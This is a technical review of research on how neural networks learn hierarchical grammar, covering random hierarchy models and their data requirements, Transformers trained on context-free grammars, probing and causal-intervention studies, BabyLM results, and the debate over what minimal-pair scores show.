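These experiments differ even more from how children learn. Children do not learn from pairs of statements and questions, and they hear intonation and see what people are talking about. McCoy and colleagues add that children may be more inclined than networks to apply what they learn from one construction to another. The artificial data also leave out questions that would distinguish the two rules, on the assumption that children never hear them, which Pullum and Scholz dispute. Finally, a small network's failure after training on 100,000 sentences is weak evidence about how a larger network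 would do with more varied data, as the results from pretrained networks show.

Researchers have begun to create the same ambiguity in real text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) used a parser to remove Wikipedia sentences that would support a hierarchical rule for agreement, such as those with another noun phrase between the subject and the verb. They trained networks on English in two stages and always left these sentences out of the second. Accuracy on agreement, where chance is 50%, was 56.0% when the first stage also lacked these sentences and 61.5% when they made up half of it. This filtering removes the most direct evidence, but a corpus of 50 million tokens may still contain other clues.

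## Studies of networks trained on sentences from a known grammar

Researchers who generate training sentences from a grammar know exactly which clues the data contain. They can also count the possible sentences, which shows whether a network could have scored well by memorising them. With the true rules, they can run the inside–outside algorithm to get the best possible prediction of a hidden word. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses an exact calculation of this kind to find the lowest average error that any network could reach at each position in a sentence, a limit that nobody can calculate for Wikipedia.

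SCAN and COGS also come from known grammars, but their rules imitate commands or English and are too irregular for a mathematical theory of how much data a network needs. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) points out that PCFGs cannot, in general, be analysed exactly. The physicists Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and their collaborators therefore use much simpler grammars with randomly chosen rules.

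### The random hierarchy model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a family of context-free grammars with four main parameters:

- L, the number of levels (the depth)
- s, the number of symbols that each rule produces (the branching)
- v, the number of symbols at each level (the vocabulary)
- m, the number of rules for each symbol

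Each level has its own symbols, and a rule replaces a symbol with s symbols from the level below. With L = 3 and s = 2, one symbol at the top becomes two, then four, then eight tokens. Each symbol has m equally probable rules. The program picks the rules once, at random, but no two symbols can produce the same group.

Cagnetta and colleagues call two groups of symbols synonyms if the same symbol can produce both. If X can become either "a b" or "c d", the two pairs are interchangeable wherever they occur, as "a cat" and "the dog" are in a grammar with a single NP category. The symbol at the top is the sentence's class. The network receives the tokens as input and must predict the class, without access to the symbols in between.

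With n_c classes and sentences of d = s^L tokens, the number of different sentences is

n_c · m^((d − 1)/(s − 1))

The exponent is the number of rules used in one tree. If L = 3, s = 2 and n_c, v and m are all 8, each tree uses seven rules and the grammar has 8 · 8⁷ = 16,777,216 sentences. These are all the possible strings of eight tokens, and each belongs to exactly one of the eight classes.

### Grouping synonyms by counting

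Suppose 17% of the sentences beginning with "a b" belong to class 1 and 9% to class 2. If "c d" is a synonym of "a b", sentences beginning with "c d" have the same percentages, because the class influences either pair only through their shared parent X. Pairs with different parents usually have different percentages, since the rules are random.

A learner can therefore treat pairs with matching percentages as a single symbol, which shortens the sentence from eight tokens to four symbols. Repeating the procedure on pairs of those symbols leaves two, and a third round leaves only the class.

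The method works once the training set is large enough for real differences to stand out from chance. For P training sentences, Cagnetta and colleagues estimate the two quantities, relative to the average percentage, as

real differences ≈ √(m·v / m^L)

chance variation ≈ √(n_c·m·v / P)

Setting them equal gives the number of sentences a deep network should need:

P = n_c · m^L

For the small grammar this is 8 · 8³ = 4,096 sentences, or about 0.02% of the 16.8 million possible ones. In a training set of that size, each pair occurs in a given position about eight times with each class. Adding a fourth level doubles the length of the sentences and multiplies the required data by eight, to 32,768 sentences, while the number of possible sentences rises to about 2.8 × 10¹⁴.

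Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks on many such grammars and recorded how many sentences it took to bring the error below a tenth of its value under random guessing. The results followed the formula closely for networks with more layers than the grammar has levels. The researchers also replaced groups of tokens with synonyms and measured how much a network's internal state changed. These swaps stopped changing the state at about the training-set size at which the network learned the task, so the networks did group synonyms, as the theory assumes.

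A shallow network has too few layers to group tokens and then group the results, so it has to learn how the class depends on all the tokens at once. Changing one token can change the class, which makes a sentence's class hard to predict from similar sentences. In experiments with four-token sentences, networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the number of possible sentences, which grows exponentially with length.

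Depth alone isn't sufficient, though. Cagnetta and colleagues also built grammars in which every group of tokens was equally common in every class, so a learner couldn't tell the classes apart by how often each group appeared. Deep networks trained on more than 90% of all the sentences from these grammars did little better than guessing.

### A proof for networks trained one layer at a time

The counting argument explains how a network could learn but does not prove that training will produce such a network. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) gave a proof for deep convolutional networks in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*.

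Their method trains one layer at a time, starting with the layer that reads the tokens. Each layer learns to predict the sentence's class from the first group alone, and applies the same weights to the other groups. Its output for a group approaches the probability of each class given that group. These probabilities are the same for synonyms, so the next layer receives nearly the same input for all of them and can treat them as one symbol. Ren and colleagues prove that the errors stay under control from layer to layer, and that the method needs roughly m^L sentences, ignoring factors that grow more slowly.

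The proof assumes that the designer knows s and has matched the network's layers to the tree. It also assumes that no group has two possible parents and that the class probabilities of non-synonyms differ by some minimum amount. Engineers normally train all layers together, which the proof does not cover. The proof also does not show that shallow networks need exponentially more data. That half of the claim is still a conjecture supported by experiments.

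### From class labels to the next word

Sentences in ordinary text have no class labels, so Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, trained networks to predict the last token of a sentence from the others. The last token serves the same purpose as the class label, since synonyms elsewhere in the sentence have the same correlations with it.

These correlations get weaker with distance in the tree. The last token correlates most strongly with tokens that have the same parent, less with those that share only a grandparent, and so on. Detecting a correlation that passes through an ancestor ℓ levels up takes about

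P_ℓ = v · m^(2ℓ − 1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

training sentences. The table applies their formulas to grammars with v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2. The third column is the average number of tokens that could still come last, out of 32. The final column is the number of different sequences that an n-gram model would have to see at least once.

| Levels learned | Earlier tokens used | Candidates left | Sentences needed by a deep network | Sequences an n-gram model must see |
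|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.7 | 340 | 256 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.1 | 22,000 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 7 | 1.7 | 1.4 million | 67 million |
| 4 | 15 | 1.4 | 89 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

For short contexts, grouping has no advantage over counting sequences. With 15 tokens of context, counting is hopeless.

When Cagnetta and Wyart trained Transformers on the three-level grammar, the error fell in steps, at roughly the predicted training-set sizes and to roughly the predicted values. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) likewise found that Transformers learn a grammar one level at a time if it is dense, meaning each symbol has many rules in effective use.

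Cagnetta and Wyart also tested the idea on real text, predicting single characters in Shakespeare's plays and in Wikipedia articles. In the Shakespeare text, correlations between characters fall with distance t roughly as t^(−1.4). According to the theory, a network then needs about seven times as much text to use twice as much context. Networks restricted to a short context stopped improving at about the predicted point. This result supports a link between the amount of text and the length of useful context. It is weaker evidence that the networks learned phrases, because spelling and topic also make nearby characters correlate.

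### Trees of varying shape

If every tree has the same shape, the third and fourth tokens always form a pair and a network never has to parse. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) removes this simplification by giving each symbol m₂ rules that produce two symbols and m₃ that produce three. The tokens "a b c" may now come from a single rule, or "a b" may form one group and "c" begin the next. The rest of the sentence often determines which grouping is right, because the wrong one does not fit into any complete tree.

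Parley and colleagues describe an algorithm that learns such a grammar from sentences and their classes:

1. Measure how each pair of adjacent tokens correlates with the class. Pairs that a single rule produces stand out, and those with the same pattern of correlations have the same parent.
2. Do the same for triples, after subtracting the part of the correlation that comes from the pairs inside them.
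3. Use the rules found so far to mark every stretch of the sentence that could come from one symbol, including false matches, and repeat the process one level up.

False matches matter less and less as the vocabulary grows, because they barely correlate with the class. The number of sentences needed is about

P = (2/p₂²)^(L − 1) · v · m₃ · m₂^(L − 1)

where p₂ is the probability that a symbol splits in two. There are usually far more three-symbol rules than two-symbol ones, yet m₃ appears only once in the formula, however many levels there are. The reason is that the learner gets its clearest evidence about the three-symbol rules at the bottom from sentences with only two-symbol rules higher up. It can then apply what it has learned in sentences of any shape. This is structural generalisation by a definite mechanism, at least in the algorithm.

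Parley and colleagues tested convolutional networks, Transformers and a network with separate components for pairs and triples, and in all three the amount of data required grew as the formula predicts. The formula does not give the absolute amount, which depended on the network's design. On three-level grammars, the Transformer needed far more sentences than the network that was given the group sizes in advance. The idea that ordinary training carries out anything like the three steps is a conjecture.

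### Transformers on long, ambiguous strings

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already trained Transformers on context-free grammars too complicated for this kind of theory. Their main grammars have seven levels, with only three symbols on each level below the top, and generate strings of up to 729 tokens, such as "3 3 2 2 1 3 1...". With so few symbols, almost any short stretch could belong to many phrases. The hardest grammar generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, but a random string has almost no chance of being valid.

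A Transformer the size of the smallest GPT-2 usually completed a string correctly after reading its first 50 tokens. Its predicted probabilities for the next token were also close to the true ones, especially when its attention used the relative distance between tokens. On the hardest grammar, using relative distance reduced the average divergence between the predicted and true probabilities from 0.0046 to 0.0004.

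Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal state. For each token in a string from the hardest grammar, the probes predicted the phrase symbol one level below the top of the tree. They were right 94% of the time with the relative-distance Transformer, compared with 69% for a network with random weights. Symbols nearer the tokens were easier to predict. The attention patterns also suggested parsing, since the last token of a phrase tended to attend to the last tokens of neighbouring phrases. A parser has to combine information about neighbouring phrases in the same way when it joins them into a larger one.

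The training objective mattered here too. DeBERTa, which is trained to fill in missing tokens using the text on both sides, scored only 78% on the same symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a missing token is usually easy to guess from the 20 or so tokens around it, so filling it in rarely requires parsing the whole string.

These were within-distribution tests, though nearly every string was new. Allen-Zhu and Li also tested openings that the grammar could not have generated, which they made by changing some of the tokens (for example, 15% of them). Transformers produced continuations for these openings, where a strict grammar would produce none, but those trained only on correct strings performed poorly. Putting errors into 10% of the training data made Transformers much better at continuing a damaged opening correctly.

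### How inside–outside computation emerges

In a later solo study, Parley combined the two approaches by training Transformers on grammars whose trees vary in shape and looking inside the models as they learned. The grammar has three levels, with eight symbols per level. Each symbol has two rules that produce two symbols and 16 that produce three. The trees have 1,872 possible shapes, and each split is equally likely to produce two symbols or three.

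The network had to predict the last token, and Parley tested it only on the largest shape, in which every rule produces three symbols. That shape has 27 tokens and uses 13 rules, so it allows 8 · 16¹³, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, possible sentences. This shape appears in training with probability (1/2)¹³, roughly once in 8,000 sentences.

The error fell in stages, and Parley could calculate the error at each stage without looking at the network. At first the network used only the two preceding tokens and couldn't tell whether they formed one group with the last token. If f is the share of possible pairs and triples that the rules allow, this confusion adds about (1 − f) · ln 2 to the error. In this grammar f is a quarter, so the number of plausible answers becomes about 1.7 times as large. The table gives the training checkpoint Parley chose to represent each stage.

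| Training steps | Sentences seen | What the prediction makes use of |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 131,000 | The two preceding tokens |
| 16,384 | 2.1 million | The same two tokens, and whether they belong to a group of three |
| 262,144 | 34 million | The rules of the lowest two levels |
| 2,097,152 | 268 million | All the rules (best possible prediction) |

Linear probes showed that the error fell at each stage when the hidden symbol needed for that improvement became readable from the network's internal states. For example, the second stage began when the network could identify the three tokens before the final group as a separate group. Two valid triples in a row are unlikely to occur by chance, so the network could then treat the last token as part of a triple too.

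By the end of training, the computation had two halves, which correspond to the inside pass and the outside pass. In Transformers with 6 or 12 layers, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle layer, and the prediction of the last token kept improving through the later layers.

Networks trained only on the largest shape used a much simpler method, in which three layers were enough and each added one level of the grammar. With mixed shapes, three-layer networks in Parley's experiments never reached the lowest possible error, even after about ten million steps. A network can rely on fixed positions if every sentence has the same shape, and must compute which tokens belong together only when shapes vary. The varied training sets built for COGS and SCAN had a similar benefit, but here the probes show a change in how the network computes its answer.

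Probes can show that a network contains information, but not that it uses the information as the algorithm would. The interpretation that the network is parsing is more convincing because its errors match those calculated for the best possible prediction. A network could hardly predict such sentences that well without doing something equivalent to parsing.

### Rare shapes and missing ones

Parley describes its result as genuine structural generalisation and the tested shape as "practically unseen". "Practically unseen" is too strong. The shape is rare, at one sentence in 8,000, but the network had seen about 33,000 examples by the last checkpoint. By contrast, the COGS training set has no sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject.

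The parts of the shape were not rare. A nine-token section built entirely from three-symbol rules uses four of them, so any symbol two levels above the tokens produces such a section with probability 1/16. The network had seen all the parts many times, but their combination was unusual. It trained on only 33,000 of 3.6 × 10¹⁶ possible examples, so it must have handled the combination by recombining rules rather than memorising. A stricter test would forbid three-symbol rules in one position during training and allow them there during testing. Parley does not establish how varied the mixture of shapes must be before a network learns to parse.

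The theory gives some reason to expect the stricter test to be harder. Its learner merges groups that have the same correlations with the rest of the sentence. In the COGS training data, "the cake" occurs both before and after the verb, but "the cake on the plate" occurs only after it. A learner that compares correlations might therefore keep the two separate, as parent annotation does in a PCFG. This argument extrapolates from random grammars. It fits the failures on the original COGS data, but does not obviously explain the improvement when the training set included other kinds of noun phrase.

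These studies make more progress on predictability than attempts to fit a formula to a trained network's output, because they derive the growth in required data and the error at each stage from the grammar, before any training. But they predict only average performance on grammatical sentences, not how a network will continue one of Allen-Zhu and Li's damaged strings.

### What random rules leave out

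The biggest omission from random hierarchy models is recursion. Each level of a model has its own symbols, so a rule like NP → NP PP is impossible and every sentence has the same depth. The results therefore do not show whether a network trained on sentences with two nested clauses can handle five. Parley and colleagues name recursive rules as a next step.

The random grammars never use the same symbol at different levels, so a network trained on them also doesn't have to learn that the same phrases can appear at more than one level. In English, for example, subjects and objects accept the same phrases, but the subject is directly below the sentence symbol in a parse tree and the object is one level further down, inside the verb phrase.

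Other simplifications probably make learning easier or more orderly than it is in natural language. All the rules of a given kind are equally common, whereas real words and constructions range from very frequent to extremely rare. Cagnetta and colleagues expect unequal frequencies to produce several thresholds instead of one. Choosing rules at random also almost guarantees useful correlations, and the networks failed when those were missing. English clearly has many such correlations, but nobody has shown that every distinction in its grammar produces one. Cagnetta and Wyart add that context-free rules describe most, but not all, of the syntax of natural languages.

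Allen-Zhu and Li found that a Transformer with only about 100,000 weights could learn a grammar extracted from the Penn Treebank. The grammar was easier to learn because its strings were short, averaging 28 tokens, and it was usually clear from neighbouring symbols which phrase they belonged to. Much of the difficulty of English must therefore lie outside its phrase-structure rules, for instance in what words mean and which words go together.

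*Opening the black box of language acquisition* (2024) says it is unclear what a machine's performance on formal languages shows about the human capacity for language. Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Tree?*, acknowledge that researchers have done little to check whether hierarchical models resemble real text, and offer one way to do so. They built n-gram models that combine the preceding tokens in pairs, layer by layer, along a tree whose shape does not depend on the sentence. On simple children's stories written by a language model, these models predicted the next token about as well as the best Transformers when both could see up to about eight tokens. With longer contexts, they fell behind deep Transformers. Das and colleagues suspect that better training methods might close the gap. But a fixed tree also can't adapt to where the phrases in a particular sentence begin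 and end, as Parley's networks had to learn to do once the shapes varied.

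## Evidence from language models trained on ordinary text

Nobody has a complete set of rules for English, so researchers can't check a model trained on ordinary text against the rules, as they can with an artificial grammar. Instead, they compare the probabilities the model gives to different sentences, look for parse trees in its internal states, or alter those states to see whether its predictions change.

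### Comparing two sentences

Marvin and Linzen tested whether models give "The author laughs" a higher probability than "The author laugh". Two such sentences, which differ as little as possible, form a minimal pair. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, is a standard English collection of 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each.

A grammatical sentence can still be very improbable, because it may express something that people hardly ever want to say. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025), Hu, Wilcox and colleagues explain why comparing pairs gets round this. They treat a sentence s as an attempt to express a message m, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

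P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m), summed over m and g

Suppose that speakers make an error with a small probability ε, and that K different errors are equally likely. If two sentences express the same message and one of them contains a single error, their model gives roughly

P(ungrammatical) / P(grammatical) = ε / K

The probability of the message, P(m), cancels out. If ε were 0.01 and K were 100, the grammatical sentence would be 10,000 times as probable as the ungrammatical one, however strange the message.

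The cancellation fails when the two sentences suggest different messages. GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about more than one moon.

GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of English pairs. Hu and colleagues then mixed the sentences together and tried five ways of using probabilities to score each sentence on its own. With the best of these, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one only about 75% of the time. Critics led by Leivada take this as evidence against the models, since people can judge a sentence on its own. Hu and colleagues reply that a sentence's probability always depends partly on its message, so no single threshold could separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical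 ones. This is a good defence of testing with pairs, but it also means that we can't tell from a model's probability for a single sentence whether that sentence is grammatical.

A correct choice also does not show which rule the model followed, and average scores can hide large differences between constructions. *QFrBLiMP* (2025), a set of minimal pairs in Quebec French, found that many of the best models beat people by 20% or more on "islands", which are phrases that a question word cannot move out of, as in the ungrammatical English sentence "What did Mary leave because John bought?". On prepositions left without their noun, even the largest models trailed people by 20 to 30%. Where the models beat native speakers, they agreed with the benchmark's labels more often than the speakers did, which could be due to the labels themselves.

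### Looking for trees in internal states

Researchers also use probes on models trained on ordinary text. The structural probe looks for dependency trees, in which each word has a link to the word it depends on. In "The mouse by the cat moves", "mouse" is one link away from "moves". "Cat" is two links away, although it is right next to the verb. The probe learns a matrix B such that

‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

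where hᵢ is the network's internal state for word i. A standard algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the shortest total distance.

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained such probes on two language models with 7 billion weights and on a large version of BERT. The probes recovered links much better than the raw internal states did. Word predictability had little effect on accuracy, which suggests that the probes don't only pick up familiar word combinations. But accuracy fell for words far apart or deep in the tree. When a subject and its verb were three words apart, even with only adverbs in between, the probes found the link about 40 percentage points less often than when the two were adjacent.

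This failure may come from the probe rather than the model, which could store distant links in a form that one matrix cannot read. A probe can also find information that the model does not use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probe accuracy predicts grammatical performance by training three kinds of tree probe on each of 32 models and comparing the results with the models' BLiMP scores. The structural probe's accuracy explained only about 5% of the variation in scores between models, and none of the three relationships was statistically significant.

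Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences in some of the hardest agreement and filler–gap sets. They compared whether the probe found the crucial link, such as the one between subject and verb, with whether the model chose the right sentence. The two results matched only 40 to 60% of the time, which could easily happen if they were unrelated. If the model were right on 70% of pairs and the probe on 60%, for example, they would match 54% of the time by chance.

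### Changing an internal state

A causal intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its internal states. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025), Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald applied one to sentences in which a phrase (the filler) appears early and leaves a gap later. After "I know who the man liked", a model predicts that the sentence will end, because "who" is the object of "liked". After "I know that the man liked", it predicts an object such as "him".

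The experiment copies one feature of the "who" sentence into the model while it processes the "that" sentence:

new state = b + a · aᵀ(s − b)

Here b is the internal state in the "that" sentence and s is the corresponding state in the "who" sentence. The list of numbers a defines a direction, and only the part of the state along that direction changes. A program learns a direction for which this change switches the model's prediction from "him" to a full stop.

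Boguraev and colleagues learned the direction from some constructions and tested it on another. They used seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses and sentences like "It was the boy that the man liked", and models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights. The direction worked on constructions it had not been learned from. It had much less effect on two controls, one of which tested subject–verb agreement. The other ended in the same "him" or full stop but had no filler, so the direction does not simply make a full stop more likely.

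This is better evidence of shared structure than a probe can give, and it led to a correct prediction about a construction that was not used to find the direction. But the shared mechanism is narrower than a rule of grammar. It transferred less well when the filler changed from a person to a thing, and did not seem to transfer between one-clause and two-clause sentences. In CCG, by contrast, "that United diverted" and "that Emma said United diverted" have the same type.

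### Training on as much text as a child hears

Llama 3 70B was trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to Griffiths and colleagues, people learn a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, and models trained on that amount have less impressive abilities. In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on transcripts of speech to children. Both predicted the transcripts well, but they tended towards the linear rule when forming questions.

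The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best model they can on a child-sized corpus. Its two main tracks limit the corpus to 10 million and 100 million words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, 2026), and the rules now also limit training to ten passes through the text (*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, 2026). In the 2026 multilingual track, the best English model, trained on about 100 million words, scored 80.75% on BLiMP, where guessing would give 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports similar scores on equivalent tests in Dutch (81.70%) and Chinese (78.60%), with 50 million words each. A child-sized corpus is therefore enough for a model to learn a good deal of grammar, at least as measured by minimal pairs.

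In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) applied the filler–gap intervention to a BabyLM model at different points in its training. They compared questions such as "Who did the teacher like?" with topicalisation, as in "The author, the teacher liked", which is very rare in speech to children. They measured the logarithm of the factor by which the intervention changed the odds between the two possible next words. If the logarithms are natural, an effect of 3 multiplies the odds by about 20, and an effect of 8 by about 3,000.

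| Tokens seen | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| 1 million | about 0.8 |
| 10 million | about 3 |
| 50 million | about 8 |
| 100 million, questions to questions | 10.6 |
| 100 million, topicalisation to topicalisation | 9.8 |
| 100 million, topicalisation to questions | 7.8 |
| 100 million, questions to topicalisation | 6.2 |

By 100 million tokens of training, the model used some of the same mechanism for both constructions, though effects were stronger within each construction than across the two. Surprisingly, a direction learned from the rare construction transferred better than one learned from the common one. This difference disappeared with further training.

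Children show signs of understanding filler–gap sentences at about 18 months, while 10 million words is roughly what a child has heard by age two to five. Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more input than a child. This is reasonable for this model, but at 10 million tokens it had seen each sentence only once, and ten passes through the same text might have produced a stronger effect. They also conclude that people must have language-specific biases. The experiment does not establish this, because children could also learn more from each sentence through more general biases, or from sound and from what is going on around them.

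### Why distant links may come late

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a reason why networks learn local patterns before distant links. Their terms are misleading here, because "syntax" means frequent local symbols in code, such as "=" and ";", and "semantics" means links such as the one between a variable and its definition.

Suppose a network should attend to a distant word but attends almost entirely to a common symbol nearby. The training signal that would raise the distant word's attention score is proportional to the attention A that the word already receives. If the nearby symbol's score is higher by 5, then

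A ≈ e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007

and the signal is less than a hundredth of what it would be with full attention. The network learns the distant link only slowly until its attention to the common symbol weakens, after which it improves quickly.

In a small Transformer trained on artificial code, Zhao and Du blocked the weight updates from common symbols, and the network learned the distant links sooner. Adding noise to the updates for variables delayed learning. The evidence from larger models is weaker. Llama 3.1 8B filled in a missing Python variable correctly 33.5% of the time. Disabling the eight attention heads most involved in linking variables to their definitions reduced this to 26.5%, but disabling eight random heads also reduced it, to 29.5%.

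The theory would fit the slow growth of the filler–gap effect in the BabyLM model. That connection is a conjecture, because Zhao and Du worked mainly with code and their natural-language tests were about entities and pronouns.

### Models that build their own trees

If hierarchy is hard to learn from limited text, a designer can make the network build a tree for every sentence. A structure-inducing language model does this without training on annotated trees. It learns to predict words, and the trees develop because they improve its predictions.

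*Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models* (Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer, 2025) compared three such designs. StructFormer and UDGN each use a small parser to predict which words depend on which, then restrict attention based on those predictions. GPST chooses a tree with a neural version of the inside–outside algorithm, then learns to generate the words and the tree together. All three models and an ordinary Transformer of similar size were trained on about 100 million tokens of BabyLM text. The table gives their accuracy on BLiMP in percent.

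| | Transformer | StructFormer | UDGN | GPST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 76.3 | 73.5 | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 85.6 | 84.2 | 73.8 | 87.6 |
| Filler–gap sentences | 75.1 | 73.8 | 68.8 | 67.7 |
| Islands | 60.2 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 50.6 |

The ordinary Transformer did best overall. GPST was slightly better on agreement but worse on gaps, where trees might have seemed most useful. GPST was clearly better on artificial strings of nested brackets longer than those in training, and its accuracy fell least when matching brackets were far apart. GPST predicts words from left to right, while the other three models fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so comparing them with GPST does not isolate the effect of trees.

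The induced trees were also unstable. Arps and colleagues trained GPST three times with different random seeds and compared its trees with ones that always branch to the left. The similarity was 16%, 30% and 40%. A model may therefore produce an explicit tree for every sentence without anyone being able to predict that tree in advance. In a PCFG, by contrast, the written rules and their probabilities determine the best tree.

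### Deep nesting in larger models

Minimal pairs seldom contain more than one or two levels of nesting. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) asked models 9,720 questions about 360 sentences with up to six centre-embedded relative clauses. Half are plausible, like "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The others have the same structure but an unlikely meaning, like "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model that guesses from world knowledge can do well only on the plausible sentences.

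The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, correctly answered the simplest questions, which ask who did what. "With reasoning" means the model wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Relative clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
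| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, the model's accuracy on the deepest sentences was almost twice as high when the sentences were plausible, a gap of 38 points. Madhusudan and colleagues corrected the automatic marking by hand only for the plausible half, but the corrections affected about 1% of the answers there, so marking errors cannot explain the gap.

Reasoning helped only in some cases. On questions that asked for the number of entities or described a noun indirectly ("What did the entity that was startled do?"), it lowered Claude's accuracy on implausible sentences with one relative clause from 95.0% to 82.5%. People's accuracy on plausible sentences was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at depths one to four, but each figure rests on 18 answers, too few to support firm conclusions from the comparison with people.

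*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested seven kinds of difficult sentence, including double centre embedding. GPT-5 averaged 88.9% with reasoning, far above the human scores. Reasoning raised its average by 23.6 points but made no difference on double centre embedding. The gain came mostly from garden-path sentences, which at first lead the reader to misread their structure.

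The evidence on long agreement dependencies is older. According to Madhusudan and colleagues, work by Yair Lakretz and others in 2021 and 2022 found that people stayed above chance on nested dependencies where LSTM performance collapsed, and that even strong Transformers failed when the dependency was long. Several generations of models have appeared since then, and newer models have also replaced Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, so none of these scores shows the limits of current models.

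### The dispute over what the scores mean

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, answer 25 commentaries on an earlier article in which they argued that language models can inform linguistics. They call one common objection the "String Statistics Strawman". The objection is that language models cannot have learned a grammar, because they learn from word sequences and, as Noam Chomsky argued in 1957, the statistics of word sequences cannot characterise a grammar.

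Futrell and Mahowald reply that a model trained on strings can still represent more than strings. A PCFG, for example, can learn its rule probabilities from sentences without parse trees. This refutes the claim that a model cannot learn such representations from strings alone, but it does not show that any particular network has learned them.

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that networks learn many separate patterns which together produce good scores. Desai and Nair cite a 2024 experiment by Howitt and colleagues, who added examples of one filler–gap construction to the training data of LSTMs and found no improvement on others. The best evidence against the sceptic's view comes from the interventions on larger Transformers, where a direction learned from some constructions worked on another. Differences in design and scale may explain the conflicting results. The limited transfer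 between clauses still gives the sceptic some support, and Futrell and Mahowald concede that these models' internal parses can be wrong and do not always generalise as people do.

Some critics test models with questions that many people would fail. Murphy and colleagues asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical if "glart" can mean an alien creature or the action of pleasing. Futrell and Mahowald, both professional linguists, were unsure of the answer, partly because it was unclear who pleases whom. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the intended answer and noted the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues add that asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tends to underestimate its knowledge of grammar, since it could have learned the grammar without learning what the word "grammatical" means.

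*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) raises a different objection, based on the distinction between competence (knowing a grammar) and performance (using it with limited time and memory). People struggle with "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died", and linguists usually attribute this to limited memory rather than to a gap in their grammar. According to the paper, there is no reason to think that more time or working memory would change what a language model does with such sentences. But Claude 3.7's accuracy on the most deeply nested implausible sentences rose from 43% to 92% when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests otherwise. This only partly answers the objection, because a model that writes out its reasoning can pair nouns and verbs by an explicit procedure, which may have little to do with how it predicts the next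 word.

The remaining argument concerns "impossible" languages, whose rules no human language seems to have, such as placing a word by counting positions in the sentence. If a model learns these as easily as English, its success with English does little to explain why human languages are the way they are. Futrell and Mahowald cite a 2024 study they wrote with Kallini and colleagues, in which every impossible variant tested was harder for a model to learn than English. They also cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible version of Italian about as fast and as well as real Italian.

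The Italian result is limited evidence about how children learn a first language, because adults may learn an artificial rule as a puzzle. The 2024 study is more relevant, since it suggests that the models' learning biases partly match the structure of human languages. But a model can still learn an impossible language, even if it does so slowly. To explain why no community speaks such a language, linguists would have to show that a modest difference in difficulty is enough to rule it out over generations, or find another cause.
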